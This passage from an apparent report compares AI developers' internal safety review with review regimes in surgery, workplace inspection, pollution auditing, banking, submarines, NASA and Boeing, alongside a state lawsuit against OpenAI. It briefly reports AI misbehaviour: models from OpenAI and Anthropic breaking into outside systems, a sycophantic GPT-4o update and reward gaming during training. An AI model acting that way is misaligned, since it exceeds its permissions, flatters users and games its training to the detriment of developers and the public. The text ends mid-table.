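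OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to OpenAI's detailed reports on the breach, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, which makes it less likely that the cause is specific to OpenAI. However, an incentive to neglect safety could affect the whole industry.

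California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to make it give up profits from any unlawful practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Even so, the changes to development and testing and the surrender of profits are the remedies most likely to change how OpenAI weighs a delay.

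A successful case would make OpenAI bear more of the harm its models cause, giving it more reason to review its plans. But the state bases part of its case on incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose. Other developers may decide to investigate less, or to record fewer of their reviewers' objections, unless courts and regulators treat hidden failures more harshly than reported ones.

Florida has brought a separate case, mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Its Attorney General likewise alleges that OpenAI put speed to market first and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. These are also only allegations, and because both states can draw on the same former employees and news reports, their similar claims are not quite independent confirmation.

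### How well the conflicts are evidenced

| Conflict | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates against review | Interviews with ethics staff; Leike's resignation | The interviews are old, and nobody has compared reviews with and without a deadline |
| Pay tied to the company's value | A former OpenAI employee gave up shares to be free to criticise it | No known case in which shares changed a reviewer's advice |
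| Reporting lines | OpenAI's own framework lets the chief executive appoint the advisers | Formal power does not show how executives use it |
| Fear of retaliation | Interviews; the dismissed researchers' accounts | OpenAI disputes the motive, and current staff have said little in public |
| Safety staff moved into other teams | OpenAI and its critics agree on much of the new structure | Its effect on decisions is unknown |

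OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a price that valued it at $852 billion, and ETV Bharat reports that a public sale could value it at up to $1 trillion. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a delayed launch lowered the company's value by 1 percent. The same employee would also lose money if a disaster ruined the company, so shares give reviewers some reason to be careful, but they do not make reviewers count harm to other people.

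Shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company later. Giving it up makes his criticism more credible, and it suggests that the public heard less from colleagues who could not afford to do the same. It is not direct evidence of what any of them wrote in a safety review.

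Fear of retaliation would be the easiest of these conflicts to measure. An outside researcher could survey current safety staff anonymously, asking whether they had withheld a concern in the past year and why. The answers would be more informative than further public statements about three people.

### Should safety staff sit inside product teams?

A company that moves its safety staff into other teams may weaken them or make them more useful. The main argument for embedding them is that they get better information. Someone who works with the engineers every day hears about a new training method while it is still easy to change, understands what it does, and can suggest an alternative. A separate unit may see only a finished plan and a summary written by the plan's supporters. Embedded specialists can also go deeper into their own fields, and a biologist and a security engineer may gain little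 from sharing a department.

The argument for a separate unit is that it is independent and can see the whole company. An embedded reviewer whose pay and promotion depend on a product manager has a reason to keep quiet. Embedded staff also tend to see only one team's decisions, so they could easily miss a pattern like the scattered warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

A separate safety team may still lack influence. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, yet Leike said it could not get enough. A company can also easily close a separate unit in a single decision. Embedded staff are harder to remove all at once, though a company can gradually give them other work without outsiders noticing.

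A developer can combine the two by placing safety staff in product teams while a head of safety decides their pay and promotion. OpenAI says that research leaders in several fields report to Jain under its new structure, which could be an arrangement of this kind. Whether it works depends on details the company has not published, such as who can overrule those leaders and whether Jain can take a disagreement to the board without the chief executive's consent. Someone would also have to compare the separate teams' findings. Embedded staff could do much of this themselves by meeting weekly to review planned changes, provided one of them had the authority to hold a change until the others had looked at it.

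## Experiments and statistical studies from other fields

No one has run an experiment that randomly assigns some AI developers to hold safety reviews and others to skip them. Hospitals, factories and pollution regulators make comparable decisions thousands of times a year, so researchers can measure what happens when they add a checklist, send an inspector or change who pays the auditor. Studies of banks and software projects also cover how much authority reviewers have and how early they act.

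| Field | Feature of review | What researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Procedure | Patients before and after hospitals adopted a checklist | Deaths fell by nearly half at eight hospitals, with no clear fall at 101 others |
| Workplace safety | Inspection | Workplaces that regulators inspected at random, and others | Between 3 and 9 percent fewer injuries, depending on the study and method |
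| Pollution | Independence | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid, and auditors whom they did not | More truthful reports and lower emissions |
| Banking | Authority | Banks with stronger and weaker risk officers | Banks with stronger ones did better in the financial crisis |
| Software | Timing | Faults that developers repaired sooner and later | No consistent extra cost for late repairs |

### Surgical checklists

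The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a short cross-cutting review that an operating team holds aloud. The team goes through its 19 items at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has an allergy or a sponge is missing. Others make people share what only they know. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the steps that could go wrong, the anaesthetist raises any worries about the patient, and the nurses report trouble with equipment. A conversation like this might have exposed the contradictory assumptions that the three AI teams relied on in the earlier invented example.

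Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of patients, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. If the checklist had made no difference, a gap in deaths that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

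The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94 percent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. At another, no patient received all six in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. Antibiotics probably explain much of the second hospital's improvement, because the share of patients given them properly rose from 30 to 96 percent and most of its complications had been infected wounds. At the first hospital, the team may have started talking to each other more, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist.

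The study's design leaves room for that doubt. Haynes and colleagues could not assign the checklist to some operating rooms at random, because the habit would have spread to the others. They also told each hospital where it was falling short before it started using the checklist, so patients treated afterwards benefited from more than the checklist. People also tend to work more carefully when they know somebody is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, but teams without an observer filled in the study's forms themselves, so they also knew about the study.

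Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in two three-month periods, with 109,341 operations before the change and 106,370 after it. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

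The checklist may still have helped, because the 95 percent confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds to a 3 percent increase. If the small fall was real, about 60 fewer people died in the second period than otherwise would have. But the Ontario figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. A pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies had estimated a 43 percent reduction in deaths, with an interval from 24 to 58 percent. The smallest reduction in that interval is larger than the largest in Ontario's.

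One possible explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. A fifth of them were having eye operations, and about 61 percent went home the same day, compared with a tenth of the patients in the eight-hospital study. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, so the mix of patients cannot explain much. The hospitals' wealth may matter more. At the four richer hospitals in the eight-hospital study, the fall in the death rate, from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, was not statistically significant either, although complications clearly fell.

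The more interesting explanation is that many Ontario teams had a checklist without really using it. After June 2010, hospitals never reported using it in fewer than 98 percent of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, did not believe such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole list in only 39 percent of operations after it became compulsory. Far fewer patients died when staff had completed it, but that comparison flatters the checklist, because a team is more likely to skip the list in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Ontario also required no formal team training, which several of the other successful studies had included. (Nearly all its hospitals did run an educational programme of some kind.)

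In a reply published by Longwoods, critics objected to the Ontario study's methods and worried that it would harm patients. One of them had helped to introduce the checklist in every Canadian province, so he had a stake in the result. One reasonable complaint is that Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which can miss complications but are much less likely to miss deaths.

Studies with stronger designs are rare. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covered 13 studies, none of which was a randomised trial. However, in 2015 Haugen and colleagues reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical units adopted the checklist in a random order and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. This makes it hard to attribute the eight-hospital result to enthusiasm alone. The checklist most likely works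 when a team uses it to prompt discussion and does little when somebody just ticks the boxes. Supporters should be careful with this explanation, though, because they could blame any failure on improper use.

Ontario's experience suggests that even 99 percent compliance with OpenAI's rule on safety justifications for research jobs would be almost no evidence that the justifications prevent harm. A more useful measure would be how often writing a justification led somebody to change the job.

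A checklist also covers only hazards that someone has already encountered. Surgeons have long known about infected wounds and missing sponges. A checklist might have caught Anthropic's wrong setting, but before the summer of 2026 a developer is very unlikely to have written an item about isolated agents setting up a message board.

A developer also could not easily repeat these studies on itself. Suppose 2 percent of its plans cause serious harm and a new checklist halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 2,300 plans with the checklist and 2,300 without it. At 200 plans a year, the study would take about 23 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before it ended.

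### Random workplace inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there. This makes the effect of inspections hard to measure, because injuries usually fall after a bad spell whether or not an inspector comes. The same problem affects anyone who judges a developer's pause by how few incidents occur in the following months.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones the regulator had not picked. Inspected firms then had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 percent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement seemed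 to last at least five years.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims because inspectors often make a company keep better records, so its own logs can show more injuries after a visit even if fewer people get hurt. AI developers have the same problem. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026, so it will probably record more misbehaviour by its agents for a while, and a rising count would not mean that its reviews had got worse.

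The study found no evidence for employers' complaint that inspections destroy jobs. The confidence interval for employment runs from a loss of 0.5 percent to a gain of 5.8 percent, so any job loss is probably small. For sales, the interval runs from a loss of 8.4 percent to a gain of 8.8 percent, so a large loss remains possible. Levine's estimate that each inspection saves employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 should be treated with caution, because direct savings on claims come to only about $33,000 over five years and the rest depends on what executives told an insurance company about their indirect costs.

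Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial. A US Department of Labor review disagreed and rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The regulator had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group of firms matched by industry, region and size. The reviewers were right, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

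A later study of a federal programme fixed the problem. According to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, each local office of the federal regulator, OSHA, entered the number of workplaces it could inspect, and software chose that many at random from a list of those with high injury rates. The researchers therefore knew which workplaces had been in the draw but were not chosen. Employers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

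Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, reports the results of the researchers' pre-planned analysis. Among 13,251 workplaces, those that the lottery selected had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, and those that inspectors visited had 4 percent fewer. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". In the published paper, Johnson and colleagues (2023) estimate a larger reduction of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

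Much of the gap probably comes from how the lottery worked. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces it selected and 28 percent of the others, so directly comparing the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. The larger estimate is closer to what a company would want to know, but the smaller one deserves more trust because the researchers could not choose their method after seeing the results.

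Either way, a single inspection seems to prevent a modest share of injuries at little cost. A federal inspection cost the government about $3,400, so even at the lower figure of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the government spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. At an AI developer, a review that stopped only 9 percent of flawed plans would not pay for itself under the starting figures of the cost condition, but it easily would if the harm were $1 billion.

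Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. This supports concentrating review on the most dangerous plans, as Meta says it does by automating its low-risk decisions. But OSHA could learn where inspections helped only because it had assigned some of them at random. Meta could learn where human review helps by sending a random sample of its automated approvals to human reviewers and counting the flaws they find.

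Judging from the published estimate, the workplaces in the federal study had roughly 27 serious injuries each over five years. Inspectors could recognise an unguarded machine and issue fines. An internal reviewer at an AI company has none of these advantages. Internal auditors have the job most similar to the reviewer's, and unannounced visits could help them in the same way they help inspectors.

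### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the theory that reviewers stay quiet if the people they review control their pay. Their two-year study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

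Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. In a way, the audits were worse than having none, because they falsely reassured the regulator.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers and the state's regulator changed four rules:

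- **Who chose the auditor.** The plant no longer did. Auditors received their plants at random, so they could not win next year's business by being lenient this year.
- **Who paid.** The money came from a central fund, at a fixed rate, so a plant could not withhold the fee or bargain over it.
- **Who checked.** Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught.
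- **What accuracy earned.** In the second year, auditors received more money if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Emissions changed much less than the reports did, but plants had to spend money to reduce them, while auditors only had to write down the right number.

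Because the same plants got the first three rules together, nobody can tell how much each rule contributed. The accuracy payments cannot explain the first-year results. The repeated measurements quite possibly produced most of the effect, in which case a developer could gain a lot from checking its reviewers without changing who appoints them. But the checks might have achieved little if each auditor had still depended on the plant for next year's contract.

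This is the most relevant of the five lines of research to AI developers. At OpenAI, the chief executive's side appoints the safety advisers, and the company also chooses its outside assessors. To apply the Gujarat result, a developer could draw reviewers for each plan from a pool, so that no product team had a regular reviewer. The board could set the reviewers' pay. A second team could repeat a random sample of the safety tests, and the company could reward reviewers whose results the second team reproduced.

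Repeating the tests would be the easiest of these measures to adopt, but it would check only part of a safety review. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the number with a legal limit, but a judgment that safeguards are "sufficient" can't be checked that way. Random assignment would also have a bigger drawback at an AI company than it did in Gujarat, where any competent auditor could take a reading, because reviewers could miss flaws in unfamiliar work. The experiment did not test how many they would miss.

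Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour only because a regulator received them and could punish a plant that broke the limit. At OpenAI, the report goes to the executive who can override it. Better incentives might therefore make reviewers' advice franker without changing the company's decisions.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that outsiders could look for elsewhere. If a developer's models kept scoring just under a capability threshold, somebody should repeat the tests. But with only a handful of frontier models a year, it would be difficult to tell a suspicious cluster from a coincidence. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers also promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and to the United States Environmental Protection Agency.

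### Risk officers in American banks

A reviewer who reports a flaw still needs enough standing for executives to listen. Banks are a good place to study this because they publish who their senior officers are and what they earn, and because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken too much risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Most of it concerns the chief risk officer. It records whether a bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and the ratio of the officer's pay to the chief executive's. The index also covers the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. It combines these measures into a single score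 that reflects what they have in common.

Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and less "tail risk" during it. Tail risk is measured by how far a bank's shares fall on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

Using pay as a sign of influence is compatible with the advice from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to keep reviewers on flat salaries. A high flat salary can show that a bank takes its risk officer seriously without giving the officer a reason to approve more trading, as a bonus for trading profits would. The index does not separate salaries from such bonuses very well, since a bonus could be the reason a risk officer is among the bank's five best-paid people.

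It is harder to show that a powerful risk officer causes a bank to lose less. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case the officer may contribute little to the bank's caution. Using the previous year's score ensures that the officer's standing came before the losses, but the board's caution could have come before both. Comparing a bank with itself over time would remove any permanent difference in its culture, but would not help if the board became more careful one year, promoted the risk officer and cut lending at the same time. Settling the question would require giving some banks a stronger risk officer for reasons unrelated to their appetite for risk, and no bank is likely to agree to that.

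The banks also went through the same crisis, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Officers who distrusted mortgages looked wise in 2008, but a different kind of crisis might have favoured a different kind of bank. Still, the result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and it would be surprising if a risk officer's standing made no difference.

The evidence from banks supports having a senior risk executive at AI developers, which most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded did not describe in their frameworks. It does not show how much safer such an executive would make them. A bank's risk officer can argue from generations of data on credit losses, but a safety executive who opposes a launch may have only a few worrying test results and an argument about a harm that has never happened. High pay will not make that argument easier to win.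 Researchers also could not build a useful version of the index for a dozen AI companies, because most do not publish what their safety staff earn and none has yet been through a crisis comparable to the one banks faced in 2008.

### Does a late repair cost more?

People who favour early review often say that faults become much more expensive to fix over time. In software, the claim goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer who collected figures from large projects in the 1970s. His book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made it famous. Boehm reported that correcting a mistake in the requirements of a large project could cost about 100 times as much once the software was in use as at the start, compared with nearer four times as much on small projects.

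People adopted the larger number as a rule of thumb and mostly forgot the smaller one. Late repairs might cost more because, when a programmer misunderstands what a customer wants, other people write code that depends on the misunderstanding, and someone eventually has to change all of it.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from around the world, carried out between 2006 and 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the question so far. They found no evidence that fixing a problem in a later phase consistently or substantially took more effort than fixing it soon after it was introduced. They claim only that the effect does not occur in all software projects, so a process meant to catch faults earlier may not save more effort than it requires.

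Both findings may be right for their own time. Boehm's engineers worked on huge systems with slow computers, and even a small change could be laborious. Automated tests now show programmers within minutes what a change has broken, and a repair can reach every user overnight. The projects in the newer study also followed a disciplined method with a lot of early checking, so the worst faults may seldom have survived long enough to become expensive to fix. If so, the study would understate the expense of late repairs at a company that checks less.

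This should make advocates of safety review more careful, but it does not weaken their case much. In the cost condition, the starting figures assume that a late repair costs $5 million and an early one $1 million. If both cost $1 million, review saves an average of $54,000 per plan instead of $94,000, so it is still worthwhile. Most of its value comes from avoiding the $45 million of harm. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of repairing software and did not try to measure the harm a fault caused before it was repaired.

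Some late repairs to an AI model are much harder than others. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update quickly because it still had a good version to go back to. When the fault lies in the training itself, staff usually cannot fix it by editing a few lines, because the model has already learned from the faulty reward. Anthropic would have lost far more than three days of training on Mythos Preview if staff had noticed the reward gaming months later, so the old rule of thumb may hold better for training than for modern software.

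Only the companies themselves could check whether repairing a flaw late takes more work. For each flaw, a developer could log which decision introduced it, when staff found it, and how many hours and how much computing the repair took. After a few hundred entries, it would know whether this was true of its own repairs. Developers have many chances to measure this, unlike the frequency of catastrophes.

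## Organisations with comparable safety mandates

The experiments on checklists, inspections and audits followed their subjects for a few years at most, so they cannot show whether reviewers keep their influence after the people who appointed them have retired. Four arrangements outside AI have longer histories: the US Navy's submarine safety programme, engineering review at NASA, the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the government's behalf, and a commissioner in Wales who reviews how public bodies provide for future generations.

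### The Navy's submarine certificates

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks and let Thresher rise.

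Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. If the others were substandard at the same rate, Thresher may have had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy had good evidence of the flaw before the dive, but it did not hold the submarine back to test the rest.

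Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. A submarine needs SUBSAFE certification to operate without restrictions, and the Navy has to maintain that certification for as long as the submarine is in service.

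Certification depends on what the Navy calls "objective quality evidence", such as weld forms, test results and signed records of each piece of work. If a record is missing, Sullivan told Congress, there is no basis for certification, however good the work was. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail. Reviewers do not have to show that a weld is dangerous, and vouching for the welder cannot replace a missing record. By contrast, when OpenAI decided to launch its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it weighed testers' vague doubts against good test scores.

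The Navy also keeps technical decisions away from the programme manager, who is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule. Specialists known as technical authorities set the standards and must approve any exception. A separate safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits the shipyards. When the programme manager presents the evidence for a certificate, representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend, and any one of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Each of these reviewers therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

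The reviewers are less independent than this may suggest. The safety office belongs to the directorate whose head certifies submarines after major maintenance, and the Navy pays everyone involved. The reviewers are independent of the manager who has to meet the deadline, but both answer to the same admirals.

SUBSAFE also covers changes made after certification. Anyone who works on a certified system has to record what they did and which standard they restored it to, and sign the record. In the earlier invented example, a similar rule might have helped by requiring the team that added the shared software store to reopen the test environment's approval, but only if the rule covered software stores.

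### How much of the Navy's record is due to SUBSAFE?

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony, so luck cannot explain the improvement. But the old rate includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two submarines: Cochino in 1949, after a battery explosion and fire, and Stickleback in 1958, after a collision. SUBSAFE does not cover fires, and certification would not have prevented the collision.

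Over about 18 years, then, one loss was of the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If such losses had continued at that rate, there would still have been an 11 percent chance of none in the next 40 years. A rate based on one sinking is very uncertain, but the record is clearly much weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests.

The best rival explanation is that the American submarine service became more careful in general, for example in how it trained crews and ran reactors. The Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines between 1970 and 2000, so improving technology did not make submarines safe everywhere. However, those losses involved fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover, so they are better evidence of differences between the navies than of the programme's effect.

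The details of Thresher's loss are the better argument for SUBSAFE. The submarine had bad joints and inspectors had a way to find them, but the Navy limited the search to stay on schedule, which SUBSAFE certification does not allow.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not consider foam a serious danger and turned down the request.

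The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike for the loss of the shuttle. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported its finding that cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and usually knew less than the engineers they were supposed to challenge, so they were unlikely to win an argument.

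The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority would be able to waive a technical standard, and it would check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies. When a programme's own managers make that decision, they can gradually stop noticing a warning. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

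Under the board's plan, NASA headquarters would pay for the authority directly. NASA's summary adds that the authority should have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

NASA already knew of an organisation that worked this way. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team closely studied the Navy's SUBSAFE programme in the second half of 2002. Forty Navy staff then visited the Kennedy Space Center from 13 to 17 January 2003, the week Columbia launched from there, and NASA briefed them on shuttle safety.

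Before shuttle flights resumed in 2005, NASA gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists with formal warrants like the Navy's. A new administrator soon changed this arrangement. Engineers with technical authority now work alongside a project, but they receive their authority and pay through one of NASA's field centres and can raise disagreements through a separate chain of command. Safety and medical staff have similar powers.

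Engineers who work alongside a project probably hear about problems sooner. But the revised version makes them less independent of the project than the board wanted, because the director of a field centre also wants the centre's projects to succeed.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reform worked. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counted two fatal accidents in 113 flights. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without a fatal accident, but there was a 68 percent chance of that even at the earlier accident rate. NASA had also modified the fuel tank and begun to inspect the heat shield in orbit, so any improvement may have come from these engineering changes rather than the reform.

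A lack of money is a possible alternative explanation for the original failure. Warwick notes that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40 percent in the 1990s. Even fully independent safety staff might have missed the danger if they had too few engineers to analyse it.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees could refuse to approve a design, but Boeing paid them and, when it developed the 737 MAX, also selected them.

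The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported on the main congressional investigation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Business Jet Traveler, the report documents several cases in which Boeing's representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

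Pressure may help explain such silences. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The rules also did not require Boeing to tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, although federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four.

Independent reviewers did not solve the problem either. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. Those experts did not work for Boeing and had reported their concerns, but their managers failed to act.

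Delegation alone is a poor explanation for the crashes. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that the practice is nearly universal in manufacturing, and major American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger. Boeing was also rushing to compete with Airbus, and it made MCAS more powerful late in development, while some FAA staff were still relying on a description of the earlier version. The committee concluded that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

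The second crash also shows the risk of keeping a product in use while its developer fixes a known hazard. Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second aircraft crashed less than five months after the first.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives and ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had made interference harder by reorganising the representatives' supervision, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

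A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that Boeing workers had left out the bolts that should have held it, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work. Under SUBSAFE's rules, the missing record would have been enough to refuse a certificate.

### The Welsh commissioner

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which was not prompted by an accident, requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to consider the long term, prevent problems, connect their goals with those of other bodies, collaborate, and involve the public. It now applies to 56 bodies.

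Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how well a public body is meeting these duties, require it to provide information, and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. The commissioner cannot stop a decision, but the body must publish its response and explain why it rejects any recommendation. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, does not require the chief executive to give public reasons for overriding the company's safety advisers.

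*Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, reviewed the law and found that commissioners had used their power to conduct a formal review only twice, both times under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act, so the number understates the power's effect.

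Lack of money seriously constrains the commissioner. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Formal reviews cost extra, and the commissioner can no longer save up for them because accounting rules have changed. The commissioner may also need to criticise the Welsh Government, which controls the office's budget.

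The results so far are disappointing. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) acknowledges that the law has changed conversations and some decisions, but concludes that it is not driving the system-wide change it was meant to bring about. Between 2014-15 and 2022-23, spending on hospital and other secondary care rose by 39 percent after inflation, while spending on primary care, which provides much of the preventive care, stayed roughly level. Over a similar period, councils spent 48 percent more on social services for children and families, but 36 percent less on community safety.

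Other pressures may have mattered more than the commissioner's lack of power. Councils' core funding fell slightly after inflation while demand rose, and the pandemic forced every public body to deal with emergencies. Without the law, they might have cut prevention even more. Comparing them with English councils, which faced many of the same pressures without such a law, would help to separate these explanations.

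The Welsh Government also rejected a proposal to set aside money for prevention, arguing in part that prevention should influence every decision and is therefore hard to isolate. The committee did not accept this argument, and it was right to be suspicious, because nobody can tell when a public body has cut preventive spending that can't be identified.

### Authority, independence and evidence

| | SUBSAFE | NASA's technical authority | Boeing's authorised representatives | Welsh commissioner |
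|---|---|---|---|---|
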